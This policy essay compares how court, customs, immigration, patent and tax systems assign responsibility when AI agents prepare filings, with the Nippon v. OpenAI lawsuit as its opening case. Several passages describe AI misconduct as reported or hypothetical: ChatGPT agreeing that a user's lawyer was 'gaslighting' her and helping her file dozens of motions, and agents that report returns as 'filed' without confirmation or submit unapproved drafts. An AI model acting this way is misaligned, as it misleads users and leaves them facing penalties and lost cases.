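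Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim in January 2024. A year later she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her that the settlement prevented this. According to Nippon, she gave ChatGPT the lawyer's correspondence and asked whether he had been "gaslighting" her, and it answered that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and continued with ChatGPT's help. The complaint lists 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in the first case, according to the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. She then brought a second lawsuit, and Kalish puts the total across both at more than 60 filings.

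Nippon Life Insurance Company of America's *Nippon v. Open AI Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, practising law without a licence and abusing the legal process. Nippon wants $10.3 million, according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*. In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that responsibility lies with people who misuse ChatGPT to file bad motions, according to Law360's entry on the case (2026). OpenAI also says that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's claims require.

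Nippon answers that it is suing OpenAI, which had its own intentions. Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT as a tool that widens access to justice while denying that it knows anything. These positions conflict less than Kalish suggests, since a legal textbook is useful without having intentions. But the comparison is hard for OpenAI to rely on, because ChatGPT, unlike a textbook, can read a letter from your lawyer and then draft a motion about it. Kalish is surely right that an unlicensed friend who did the same work for Dela Torre would be in legal trouble.

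Older software cases support both sides. *In re Reynoso*, the 2007 bankruptcy decision described earlier, also held that the web program's seller had practised law without a licence. In 1999, a federal judge in Texas ruled similarly on Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that produced legal forms. The Texas legislature promptly exempted software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court set the ruling aside. Both products were designed to make legal documents, while ChatGPT has many other uses, so a judge could treat it differently. Nippon is also an unusual plaintiff, because licensing laws mainly protect clients from incompetent helpers and Nippon was the user's opponent.

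Nippon's choice of statute may matter too. Illinois has a 1917 law that specifically bans corporations from providing legal services, but Nippon relied on an older law about unlicensed individuals. If Nippon loses because of that choice, the decision will be little help in predicting whether another plaintiff could succeed.

Stanford Law School's article argues that the real problem was the product's design rather than an invented citation. That seems a better description of what went wrong, because even accurate citations would not have given Dela Torre a right to reopen the case. The useful response would have been to tell her so before the first motion.

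The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, brought a case against DoNotPay, a subscription service that called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's and employed no lawyers to check it. In an order finalised in February 2025, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming without evidence that it performs like a real lawyer.

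The FTC only had to decide whether DoNotPay's advertising was true, not whether the company practised law. The same approach could work against a supplier that promises expert-quality filings from its tax or immigration agent. It would not work against one that advertises honestly but whose agent makes expensive mistakes.

### Customs declarations

A company that brings goods into the United States files an entry stating what the goods are and what they are worth. The importer, or a broker with the importer's written authority, declares that the prices and other statements are true to the best of their knowledge. The Tariff Act requires the importer to use reasonable care in classifying and valuing the goods. Hiring a competent broker and giving them full information helps show that care, but the importer remains responsible for the duty.

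Customs penalties can be far heavier than tax penalties. Suppose an importer relies on an AI agent that assigns a 3% duty to goods that should carry 10%. On a $100,000 shipment, the government loses $7,000. The importer owes that amount, plus a penalty of up to twice the loss for negligence ($14,000) or four times the loss for gross negligence ($28,000). Neither penalty can exceed the domestic value of the goods. The maximum for negligence is ten times the 20% rate for careless tax returns, although customs officers can settle for less. In court, once the government has proved the error, the importer must prove that it wasn't negligent.

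Customs law excuses clerical errors and mistakes of fact unless they form part of a pattern of negligence, and an electronic system's unintended repetition of a clerical error does not by itself count as such a pattern. If an agent copies one mistyped price onto 200 entries, the importer could therefore be better off than a tax preparer whose software repeats a mistake. The exception probably doesn't cover a wrong tariff code, because choosing a code is a legal judgement.

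Importers can do their own paperwork, but anyone who conducts "customs business" for someone else needs a broker's licence. A ruling by US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) explains that customs business includes classification and valuation. Brokers must exercise responsible supervision and control over the work, including work by their unlicensed employees. In assessing this, CBP considers factors such as staff training and how closely a licensed broker is involved. A broker who fails in this duty risks a penalty of up to $30,000 or the loss of the licence. The rule doesn't mention AI agents, but a broker who let one send entries that nobody examined would find it hard to argue that they had supervised the work.

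CBP has also ruled directly on software, and has been stricter than the IRS. In 2009, it considered a contractor that planned to scan shipping documents and extract the data for entries. CBP held that the contractor would be doing customs business, even though a licensed broker would send the entries, because the contractor's technology would determine which classification and value the broker transmitted. In tax, copying data from a document usually counts as clerical help.

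A January 2026 ruling by US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), HQ H350722, covers an AI tool that suggests tariff codes after an importer describes a product. Countries share the first six digits of these codes, and the next two determine the American duty. The tool's supplier may suggest six digits without a licence if the information is general and unconnected to a planned import. The supplier may not suggest eight or ten digits to customers who have hired a broker through its platform, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Clarifies Limits for Importer Services Tech Platforms*. The ruling also requires a licence to file Form 5106, which registers an importer, for someone else. The law firm Barnes Richardson notes that CBP had never said this explicitly before.

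The six-digit limit is easier for a software designer to apply than tax law's test of whether help is "substantive". But the importer needs the remaining digits to pay the right duty, and the tool can't provide them. It is also unclear how the limit applies to a general chatbot. According to CBP, the customs service said in 2001 that even a "possibility" of using classification data on an entry was enough to require a licence. Taken literally, that would cover any chatbot asked about a tariff code. The 2026 ruling puts more weight on the connection to an actual shipment, which is a more sensible test.

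A disclaimer doesn't remove the need for a licence. In another ruling, a seller gave its customers ten-digit codes for its own goods and told them to have an expert verify the codes. CBP still treated this as customs business, according to the law firm GDLSK. A notice telling users to check with a professional therefore probably won't exempt an AI supplier from the licence requirement.

### Immigration forms

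An applicant for a visa, a green card or citizenship usually signs the form personally. Under federal regulations, whoever signs certifies under penalty of perjury that the form and the evidence submitted with it are true. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) doesn't accept a stamped or auto-pen signature on a paper form, and a lawyer normally can't sign in the applicant's place.

Most forms have a separate section for anyone else who prepared them. The preparer gives their name and contact details and declares, also under penalty of perjury, that they completed the form at the applicant's request and from information the applicant provided or approved. The section is written for a human preparer. If an applicant uses an AI agent at home, there is no obvious person to complete it, and the form will look as if the applicant filled it in alone. A person who is paid to prepare a falsely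 made application and deliberately conceals their role can go to prison for up to five years.

Only lawyers and certain other representatives may give legal advice on an immigration application. These representatives include non-lawyers whom the Justice Department has accredited to work for approved charities. The regulations allow anyone else to help fill in the blanks on a printed form if they charge no more than a nominal fee and don't present themselves as qualified in immigration matters. States can add their own rules. California, for example, requires immigration consultants to post a $100,000 bond, from which cheated customers can seek compensation.

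An AI agent that types a name and address into the right boxes does the kind of work this exception describes. If it tells the applicant which form to file, or whether an old arrest matters, it is giving legal advice. A product advertised as having immigration expertise doesn't fit the exception, even if it only fills in blanks. No court appears to have decided whether the supplier of such an agent is practising immigration law. The outcome in Chicago won't bind the immigration authorities.

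The consequences of an error in an immigration filing can be much worse for the applicant than a tax penalty. A mistake can lead to a refusal, a lost fee or a missed deadline. Someone who wilfully misrepresents an important fact can be permanently barred from the country unless they obtain a waiver. Suppose an agent wrongly answers "no" to a question about past arrests because it found no police records in the applicant's folder. An applicant who missed the error did not lie wilfully, but may have to convince an officer of that.

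In *Matter of Valdez* (2018), the Board of Immigration Appeals held that signing an immigration application creates a strong presumption that the applicant knows and accepts its contents. Evidence of fraud, deceit or another person's wrongdoing can overcome the presumption. An AI agent's accidental misreading is none of these, so an applicant who trusted an agent could be in a weaker position than one deceived by a dishonest consultant.

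People facing deportation can sometimes reopen a case because their lawyer was incompetent. In *Hernandez v. Mukasey* (2008), a federal appeals court refused to extend that remedy to someone who had knowingly relied on a non-lawyer. A court that followed this decision would almost certainly also refuse it to someone who had relied on a chatbot. Of the four systems, immigration gives filers the least protection from someone else's mistake, and its filers are often the least able to check the form, particularly if they don't read English well.

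### Patent applications

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has the most direct rules on AI. Its main document is the *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024), which the USPTO's *Artificial intelligence resources* page still listed in April 2026. The guidance explains how existing rules apply to AI tools. It permits their use and creates no new duties, according to the USPTO's *Practitioner use of AI webinar*.

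A person must sign every patent filing with the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), even if AI drafted all of it. Filing certifies that statements made from the signer's own knowledge are true and that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry, much as in Rule 11. The signer therefore has to review the document, as Manatt's *New Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice Before USPTO* explains. USPTO rules also require people who sign electronically to enter their own signatures, so an AI agent may not do it for them.

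AI tools can't be authorised users of the US Patent and Trademark Office's (USPTO) filing systems, according to Sterne Kessler's *Key Considerations When Using AI Tools to Draft and File Documents*. An AI agent may therefore prepare a patent application, but a person has to log in and submit it. The IRS has no equivalent rule for an agent that works through a consumer tax website. The USPTO's approach is less convenient but avoids most of the difficult questions about who made a filing.

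Inventors may file their own patent applications. A company must use a registered patent attorney or agent, as must anyone else who pays for representation. Patent agents don't have to be lawyers, but they must have a technical background and pass the patent office's exam.

If a signer makes no reasonable inquiry, the Office can strike out the paper, give it less weight or end the proceeding, and it can discipline a registered practitioner. The filer's greatest risk comes later, when a competitor attacks the patent in court. A judge can refuse to enforce the whole patent if someone deceived the Office to get it. Since *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011), the competitor has had to prove a specific intent to deceive, so an invented test result that nobody noticed should not be enough. If the inventor noticed it and said nothing, the patent could be unenforceable.

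The US Patent and Trademark Office has no general requirement to disclose AI use. Applicants must disclose it only if it is material to whether the invention can be patented. It might be material if some part of the claimed invention was not conceived by a human. In November 2025, the Office issued guidance confirming that the ordinary test of inventorship applies whether or not AI was used.

In a pilot programme, the Office also uses AI to search earlier patents for some applications, and sends the applicant up to ten documents, ranked by relevance, before an examiner begins work. The applicant doesn't have to respond, but can amend or abandon a weak application at that stage. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026) reports only 169 petitions to take part by mid-April and suggests that patent lawyers doubt the quality of the results. The idea is still attractive because the receiving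 authority knows what is in its own files and can warn the filer before an error becomes expensive.

### The four systems compared

| Filing | Who signs | What the signature certifies | Who may help for pay | What an error can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal court paper | The lawyer, or a party without one | A reasonable inquiry into the law and facts | Licensed lawyers | Signer: fines, costs or suspension. Client: possibly the case |
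| Customs entry | The importer or an authorised broker | Prices and other statements are true to the best of their knowledge | Licensed brokers | Importer: the duty, plus up to twice the loss for negligence. Broker: up to $30,000 or the licence |
| Immigration form | The applicant, and any preparer separately | The form and evidence are true, under penalty of perjury | Lawyers and accredited representatives; others may only fill in blanks for a nominal fee | Applicant: refusal, or a lasting bar for wilful misrepresentation |
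| Patent paper | A registered practitioner, or an inventor without one | Statements are true and the signer made a reasonable inquiry | Registered patent attorneys and agents | Signer: discipline. Owner: a rejected paper, or an unenforceable patent after deceit |

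## Which way of dividing responsibility works best?

Courts and the customs, immigration and patent authorities all want a person's signature, but they disagree about who else should pay for a mistake. Legislators face the same choice over tax returns that AI filing agents prepare. They have five main options:

1. The filer alone answers for the return.
2. The supplier answers for it as a paid preparer.
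3. A licensed professional must approve every return.
4. The government registers and tests agents, and excuses filers who use them properly from penalties.
5. The tax authority checks or pre-fills the return before it binds anyone.

The filer owes the correct tax under all five rules. They differ in who pays the penalties, who checks the return and who has to correct a faulty one.

### One error, and 10,000 copies of it

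Suppose a self-employed courier pays $120 for an agent to file a tax return and gives it accurate records. The agent applies an outdated depreciation rule to the courier's van, so the return shows $14,000 of tax instead of $20,000. The courier owes the missing $6,000 plus interest. Because the gap is over $5,000, the courier may also owe the 20% accuracy-related penalty, which is $1,200, or ten times the price of the agent. If the supplier counts as a preparer, it could owe the minimum penalty of $1,000, because half of its fee is only $60.

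Now suppose that 10,000 customers have the same kind of van and the agent makes the same error for all of them.

| | One customer | 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the agent | $120 | $1.2 million |
| Tax underpaid | $6,000 | $60 million |
| Filers' penalties, if nobody has a defence | $1,200 | $12 million |
| Supplier's preparer penalties | $1,000 | $10 million |

McLaughlin (2023) argues in *Rethinking Return Preparer Penalties* that the current penalties are too small to deter most preparers and supports raising the minimum amounts. That may well be right for a careless preparer with a few hundred clients, but for this supplier, the existing minimum is already more than eight times what it earned from the returns. If Congress raised the minimum with human preparers in mind and also applied it to software, one bad update could bankrupt a small company.

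### Who can prevent, pay and insure

Lawyers and economists often assign a loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. For the depreciation error, that is clearly the supplier. If each of the 10,000 customers paid an accountant $150 to check the van's depreciation, they would spend $1.5 million to find one fault. The supplier could find it by running this year's rules on a set of test returns, which might cost $20,000.

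The answer is different for personal facts, because the courier knows how many of the van's miles were for deliveries, while the supplier would have to investigate 10,000 people's driving. The government may be able to check income most cheaply when an employer or bank has reported it. ETAAC, the IRS's advisory committee on electronic filing, points out that correcting a return afterwards costs the IRS more than matching it against other reports before sending a refund.

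Ability to pay also matters, because a penalty has little effect on a company that cannot pay it. A supplier whose only income is $1.2 million cannot pay $10 million, though a large software company could. The courier may struggle to pay too, but only the penalty and interest are a real loss, since the courier owed the $6,000 of tax anyway.

Insurance doesn't fully solve this, because errors that affect every customer at once are hard to insure. If 10,000 accountants each had one client with such a van and a separate 5% chance of getting the rule wrong, an insurer could expect to pay close to $600,000 in penalties every year. If one agent served all 10,000 clients with the same 5% chance of error, the insurer could expect to pay nothing in 19 years out of 20 and $12 million in the other. It would have to charge extra for holding that much money in reserve, or cap the policy well below $12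 million.

The tests can therefore point to different people. A small supplier may be best placed to prevent an error but least able to pay for the resulting loss. Requiring suppliers to carry insurance would do little for the courier unless the minimum cover was large enough for a fault that affects every customer at once.

### The filer alone answers

Making the filer responsible is simple because the IRS doesn't have to work out whether a person or a program made the mistake. The filer signs the return, knows the underlying facts and benefits if the tax is too low. The rule also gives filers a reason to read what they sign. *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software* (Marr, 2013) defends a strict version of it and argues that the Tax Court was wrong to excuse Olsen, the attorney who made a data-entry error in his software. According to Dynamic Business, the Australian Taxation Office said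 in 2026 that taxpayers remain accountable for their information even if they used AI tools.

This rule is harsh on the courier, who could not have found an outdated formula by reading more carefully. The $1,200 penalty would therefore punish the courier without preventing the next error. Mock and Shurtz, the law professors who studied the "TurboTax defence", similarly objected that an accountant's client can often escape a penalty that a software user has to pay. In the same newspaper article, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *Taxpayers Should be Able to Use Geithner/TurboTax Defense*, they noted that the IRS had waived Timothy Geithner's penalties, which it does not usually do for ordinary taxpayers.

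The law firm Wood LLP raises a practical difficulty with their proposal, which is telling the software's errors from the user's. This was a good objection to a general excuse for people who typed in their own figures, but it is weaker when an agent logs each document it reads and each figure it enters.

The reasonable-cause defence, which supporters of the filer-only rule could also cite, gives people like the courier only limited protection. Parker Tax Publishing reports that in *Huang*, a federal district court refused to dismiss a taxpayer's claim that she had reasonably relied on TurboTax. But that decision only let her argue the point. Each of the 10,000 customers would have to make the same argument separately, and hiring a lawyer to dispute $1,200 could easily cost more than the penalty.

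### The supplier answers as a paid preparer

The IRS's 1985 rulings on software companies are the precedent for treating the supplier as a tax return preparer. In the example, a possible $10 million bill would give the supplier a strong reason to test its depreciation rules before each filing season. Congress or the Treasury would need to settle who pays, because the current penalty applies first to an individual rather than the company.

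The rule would give the courier limited protection, because the $1,000 goes to the government and the courier may still owe $1,200. The courier could argue that relying on a legally recognised preparer was reasonable, but that argument would succeed only if a court accepted that a company can give professional advice through a program. Congress could instead make the supplier reimburse its customers' penalties, which would bring the supplier's total bill for the shared fault to as much as $22 million.

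A bill that large might drive small suppliers out of business, or make them refuse returns with complicated deductions. Congress could reduce these risks by capping the penalty for a single fault, with a lower cap for a supplier that finds the error itself, tells every affected customer and pays for the corrected returns. Without some reward for disclosing the fault, a supplier that discovered it in July would have a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

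### A licensed professional approves every filing

Ryan Costello, the former congressman who wants federal standards for AI in tax preparation, is the clearest advocate of professional approval. In a March 2026 article for Bloomberg Government, he describes a letter he sent to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the month before. It asks for four things:

- compulsory disclosure when AI helps to prepare a return
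- compulsory human oversight
- a ban on some uses of AI in complex tax matters
- closer audits of AI work that nobody has properly supervised

Costello argues that an algorithm can't exercise independent judgement, verify facts or take responsibility as an accountant can. He cites a survey in which Canadian tax professionals said businesses were losing money after relying on AI advice. The survey is weak evidence of how often the advice is wrong, because tax professionals mostly see the clients who need help fixing mistakes, and they compete with the software.

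His argument is strongest for the returns he has in mind, business claims for complex benefits such as the research credit, because a company claiming a large credit can afford a reviewer. The rule would be much harder to apply to everybody. More than 160 million individuals file returns each year, and about 296,000 attorneys, accountants and other credentialed practitioners are registered to prepare them. If these practitioners had to approve every return, each would have about 540 to read, or roughly ten every working day of an 11-week filing season, on top of their existing work.

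Congress could widen the pool by setting standards for the preparers who have no credentials. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who leads the IRS's internal watchdog, has long asked for this. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *2025 Purple Book* (2024) points out that barbers and beauticians generally need a licence and argues that tax preparers should have to pass a competency test. Bills in Congress go some way towards this:

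- H.R. 1983, introduced in March 2025, would bring all paid preparers under the Treasury's rules of practice. They would have to pass an exam and a background check and take continuing education, according to Congress Docket.
- The Taxpayer Assistance and Service (TAS) Act, introduced in the Senate in February 2026, would let the IRS deny, suspend or revoke the identification number of an incompetent or dishonest preparer. The IRS would have to publish its final decisions to suspend or revoke, according to Thomson Reuters' *New report fuels calls to regulate uncredentialed tax preparers*.

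The Senate Finance Committee approved the TAS Act by 26 votes to 1 on July 30, 2026, as Leddy reports in *Senate panel advances broad tax administration reform package*. Thomson Reuters writes that the bill would set minimum requirements for preparers, but the Taxpayer Advocate Service says it stops short of universal minimum standards. The power to revoke a preparer's identification number is safer to rely on, and it would at least let the IRS remove a preparer who kept signing AI drafts without reading them.

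These rules are for people. Exams and background checks make no sense for a program, and when a filer uses an agent at home, the IRS has no preparer to discipline.

Even a rule requiring an accountant to approve every return might not protect the courier. Suppose 20 accountants each approve 500 of the 10,000 returns and none of them notices the error in the formula. Each accountant could owe up to $500,000, while the supplier that wrote the formula might owe nothing. The accountants would lose the reasonable-cause defence because each repeated the error 500 times. Review often becomes a formality when reviewers have too much to check, so it would be better to require approval only for items that need legal judgement, such as the van, and use cheaper checks for the wage statements.

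### Registered agents and excused filers

Under the fourth rule, a regulator would test agents before they went on sale, and a filer who used one properly would owe no penalty for its mistakes. The United States has parts of this idea but no working scheme. Mock and Shurtz want the Treasury to define when a person may rely on software. In a report on return preparers, The Tax Institute at H&R Block (2014), part of the industry, proposed a working group to set standards for tax software.

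The courier would still pay the $6,000 and interest but would avoid the $1,200 penalty without hiring a lawyer. Across 10,000 customers, the government would give up $12 million in penalties unless it charged the supplier instead.

Registration would be useful even though no set of tests can cover every taxpayer. A regulator could suspend an agent until its supplier fixed a known error, which the Free File agreement never required. Government approval might encourage people to stop reading their returns, depending on the conditions for relief. A filer who never opened the return, or who missed an error as obvious as a $2 million mortgage deduction, should not get relief.

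### What Australia does

Australia has run a version of this system for human agents since 2010. Anyone who provides a "tax agent service" for a fee must register with the Tax Practitioners Board. Such a service includes working out what a client owes, advising on it or dealing with the ATO, if the client can reasonably be expected to rely on it. In return for using a registered agent, clients get a "safe harbour" from some penalties. Smailes and McDermott (2010), in *An Admirable Safe Harbour?*, set out its four conditions:

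1. The client engaged a registered agent.
2. The client gave the agent all the relevant tax information.
3. The agent, not the client, made the false statement or missed the deadline.
4. The failure did not result from the agent's recklessness or intentional disregard of the law.

The normal Australian penalty for carelessness is 25% of the unpaid tax. A courier whose registered agent used the wrong depreciation rule, leaving a shortfall of A$6,000, would therefore avoid a A$1,500 penalty. The agent doesn't have to pay that sum instead, but the tax office can refer the agent to the Tax Practitioners Board, which, according to its *Safe harbour* page, may investigate whether the agent took reasonable care.

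Under the fourth condition, a client gets relief if the agent was careless but not if the agent was reckless, even though the client of a reckless agent has had worse service and may have behaved just as well. Tribunals can soften this by reducing the penalty. REB's *AAT reduces penalties for reckless claims based on incorrect tax agent advice* describes the case of a Mr Munkayilar, who had wrongly claimed course fees on his agent's advice. The tribunal called the claims reckless and refused the safe harbour because he had not given the agent all the relevant information. But it cut his A$6,065 penalty by 85%, to about A$910, because he had trusted the agent.

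Clients can also have trouble proving what they handed over. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) accepts an agent's admission as proof that the client supplied everything in time, but the admission may lead to a disciplinary investigation of the agent. If the agent disputes the client's account and the client has no other proof, the client gets no relief for a late return, according to the ATO's *Safe harbour* page. An AI agent's log would help here if the client had a copy.

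Smailes and McDermott broadly approve of the system but worry that it may excuse careless clients. They describe a case from before the safe harbour existed, in which an agent wrongly deducted the interest on Mr Necovski's home mortgage. A tribunal blamed Necovski as well as the agent because he had signed his returns without reviewing them properly. The safe harbour provision contains nothing about the client's own care, so someone like him might now escape the penalty by handing over all his papers and reading nothing. An American version could prevent this by requiring the filer to read the return.

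### How Australia treats software and AI

Australia's system is less helpful for people who use an AI agent at home. The Tax Practitioners Board's main guidance on software, *Digital service providers and the Tax Agent Services Act 2009* (2015, last updated April 2026), classes standard accounting software as a "tool". Its supplier need not register, even if the software calculates tax and sends the return. To avoid needing to register, the supplier should show the client the data it is about to send, let the client review and verify it, and keep evidence that the client did so.

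A supplier that gives customised advice is more likely to need registration. The Board's examples include a help desk that interprets tax law for a client's own circumstances, and software configured to produce a specific tax outcome. A notice that the supplier is not a registered agent counts in its favour but is not decisive. A supplier also cannot avoid registration by bundling the advice with other services. This would help settle whether the supplier of a general-purpose agent must register when its $20 monthly fee covers a tax return and 39 other jobs.

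An AI filing agent fits both descriptions. It can show the client the finished return for approval, as a tool should, but it also decides how the law applies to that client's papers. The second feature should matter more, because a courier who reads the return still depends on the agent's judgement about the van. But the guidance doesn't discuss AI agents, so a supplier could reasonably argue the opposite. Morton (2024) identified possible gaps of this kind in Australia's safety net as people start to rely directly on code instead of a person.

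A supplier could register if it employed enough registered individuals to supervise the service, or it could engage a registered agent to do or oversee the work. Australia therefore registers people and companies but does not test the program, and such testing is a large part of what the fourth rule would require.

The Tax Practitioners Board published its newest guidance, *The use of Artificial Intelligence and the Code of Professional Conduct* (2026), on July 22. It covers tools that act on a user's behalf without continuous human intervention. The Board tells registered agents, who remain responsible for the result, to verify AI output at each step and document the checks. Brownlee (2026) reports in *TPB's AI guidance fails to address 'most significant compliance risk', warns NTAA* that an accountants' association had complained that the draft did not deal properly with AI features inside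 existing software. The final version lists these features among the functions it covers but sets no separate rules for them.

As a result, two couriers with the same AI error on their returns could be treated differently. The safe harbour applies if a courier hires a registered agent who uses AI, but not if the courier uses an AI tool at home without an agent. The courier without an agent could still argue that they took reasonable care, which is a defence under the ordinary Australian rules. Smailes and McDermott defended a similar distinction in 2010 because people who prepared their own returns were responsible for their own errors. That reasoning is much weaker when the person at home has left the legal judgement to a program.

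### The authority checks first

The last rule would move the checking to the start. Mock and Shurtz suggest that the IRS offer to calculate people's tax itself. ETAAC more modestly proposes that some reports of pensions and card payments reach the IRS by January 31 instead of March 31, by which time taxpayers have already filed more than 80 million returns. Senators added a similar change to the TAS Act so that the IRS could verify income and withholding before paying refunds, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Chairman's Modification to the Provisions of the Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act*.

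ETAAC also recommends letting authorised outside parties "pull" these reports from the IRS on demand. This would be particularly useful for AI agents, which would receive the figures as data instead of reading them from a photograph, and would also receive forms the filer had forgotten.

Early checking would do little to catch the error in the courier's van depreciation, because nobody sends the IRS a report of the correct figure. If the $6,000 error had come from a misread pension form, the IRS could have flagged the mismatch when the return arrived. The courier and the other 9,999 customers could then have corrected their returns before any penalty or interest built up.

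An income check could lead the IRS to hold up good returns, as its identity-theft filters already do. About 54% of the returns those filters catch, or nearly 1.3 million, turn out to be genuine, according to National Taxpayer Advocate figures that ETAAC cites. Where a thief had filed first, the real taxpayer's case took an average of 676 days to resolve in the 2024 fiscal year. Comparing two income figures is much simpler than detecting a thief, so these numbers don't predict the error rate of an income check. But they do suggest that the IRS should message the filer immediately about a mismatch instead of holding the refund until an employee can review it.

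### When the cause changes

So far the agent has been at fault. The rules perform very differently when the courier lies, or when the agent misses the deadline or files without permission.

| Rule | Agent applies the wrong law | Filer lies to the agent | Agent misses the deadline | Agent files without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filer alone | Punishes someone who could not see the fault | Works well | Works if the filer can tell whether the return arrived | Punishes the wrong person |
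| Supplier as preparer | Works well | Works if the agent ignored obvious signs | Needs a new penalty | Needs a new penalty |
| Professional approval | Works if the reviewer checks the rule | Works if the reviewer asks questions | Little help | Works if the agent cannot file alone |
| Registration and relief | Works well | Refuses relief to the filer | Works well | Works if registration requires a lock |
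| Authority first | Rarely works | Works if someone else reported the income | Works if the authority alerts the filer | Works if the filer must confirm |

**False statements.** If the courier invents repair bills and saves $6,000 in tax, the courier should pay the penalty, as most of the rules provide. A preparer may rely in good faith on what a client says, and Australia's safe harbour requires the client to provide the relevant information. The supplier should share the blame only if its agent suggested the lie or ignored signs that a competent preparer would have questioned. The number of similar claims can help show whether the courier or the agent is at fault. If one courier claims invented repairs, the courier is probably dishonest, but if 10,000 customers of the same agent claim almost identical repairs, the IRS should look at how the agent asks about repairs.

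Suppose the return is correct and shows $6,000 of unpaid tax, but the agent files it six weeks late. The penalty is 5% of the unpaid tax for each month or part of a month, so six weeks counts as two months and the courier owes $600. If the same thing happened to 10,000 customers, they would owe $6 million in total. Treating the supplier as a preparer would not help, because the preparer penalty for unreasonable positions doesn't cover late filing.

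Under current US law, a taxpayer whose preparer fails to file a return on time still pays the penalty. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Purple Book* (2026) asks Congress to let relying on a preparer to file electronically count as reasonable cause for waiving the penalty, because clients often find it hard to verify that an electronic return has been submitted. Someone who used an AI agent would benefit only if the agent's supplier counted as a return preparer or Congress explicitly extended the relief to AI agents. Australia already excuses a client whose registered tax agent had all the necessary information in time.

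Preventing filing failures would be cheaper than assigning responsibility for them afterward. The IRS could send rejection notices directly to the filer, and an agent could keep checking until the IRS accepted the return. It would also make sense to create a penalty for suppliers whose agents report a return as "filed" without checking that it was accepted.

**Unauthorised submissions.** If the agent sends a draft that the courier never approved, the courier has probably not made a return. Charging the courier would punish someone whose only mistake was giving a program access. The supplier can prevent the problem cheaply by blocking the agent from submitting until the user approves the final version. The Australian conditions for software have much the same effect.

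According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Senate bill targets preparers who break the law, expands IRS reforms*, existing American penalties don't cover a preparer who alters a return after the client has signed it, and the TAS Act would change that. A House bill, the U.S. Congress' *Taxpayer Protection and Preparer Proficiency Act*, would also penalize preparers who improperly alter returns, partly by changing the definition of "return". Both bills are aimed at human preparers, so Congress would need to extend them to suppliers and to cases where an agent sends an unapproved draft without changing a figure. The IRS could also ask filers to confirm each return through an account that the agent can't open, which would make identity theft harder too.

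### People who cannot afford a professional

The filer-only rule keeps the agent cheap but leaves the risk with the person least able to bear it. Someone who chose a $120 agent because they couldn't afford an accountant could owe ten times that amount for an error they had no way to find.

Supplier liability spreads the cost of penalties across all customers. If one return in 100 led to a $1,000 penalty, the supplier would need to add about $10 to the price of each return. The greater risk for poorer filers is that suppliers would turn away people who claim the earned income credit, because its rules about where children live are complicated. Some of those people would then go to ghost preparers, who are hard to find when the return is wrong.

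Compulsory professional approval would cost them the most. A $150 review would more than double the price of the courier's return. Critics of licensing fear that stricter standards would drive out affordable preparers. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2025) answers that the draft TAS Act strikes a reasonable balance between protecting taxpayers and limiting the burden on preparers. That is a fair defense of a rule for people who already charge for their work, but it doesn't justify making someone with one job and a savings account hire a professional they wouldn't otherwise need.

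Checks and pre-filled returns from the tax authority are free for the filer, but they would help families with children and people with cash jobs least, because the IRS lacks the facts that matter most on their returns. These filers are also more likely to need their refunds quickly, so a check that delayed a refund could do more harm than a small error.

Registration could work well for poorer filers if it covered cheap and free products. Australia's relief depends on engaging a registered agent, so it is least useful to people who can't pay for one. In the United States, where 43% of individual taxpayers don't use a paid preparer, copying that condition would leave tens of millions of people without relief. Congress could instead give relief to filers who use a tested product, free or paid. A free AI agent would still need funding for testing and insurance, and a charity or small company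 might not be able to afford either without public money.
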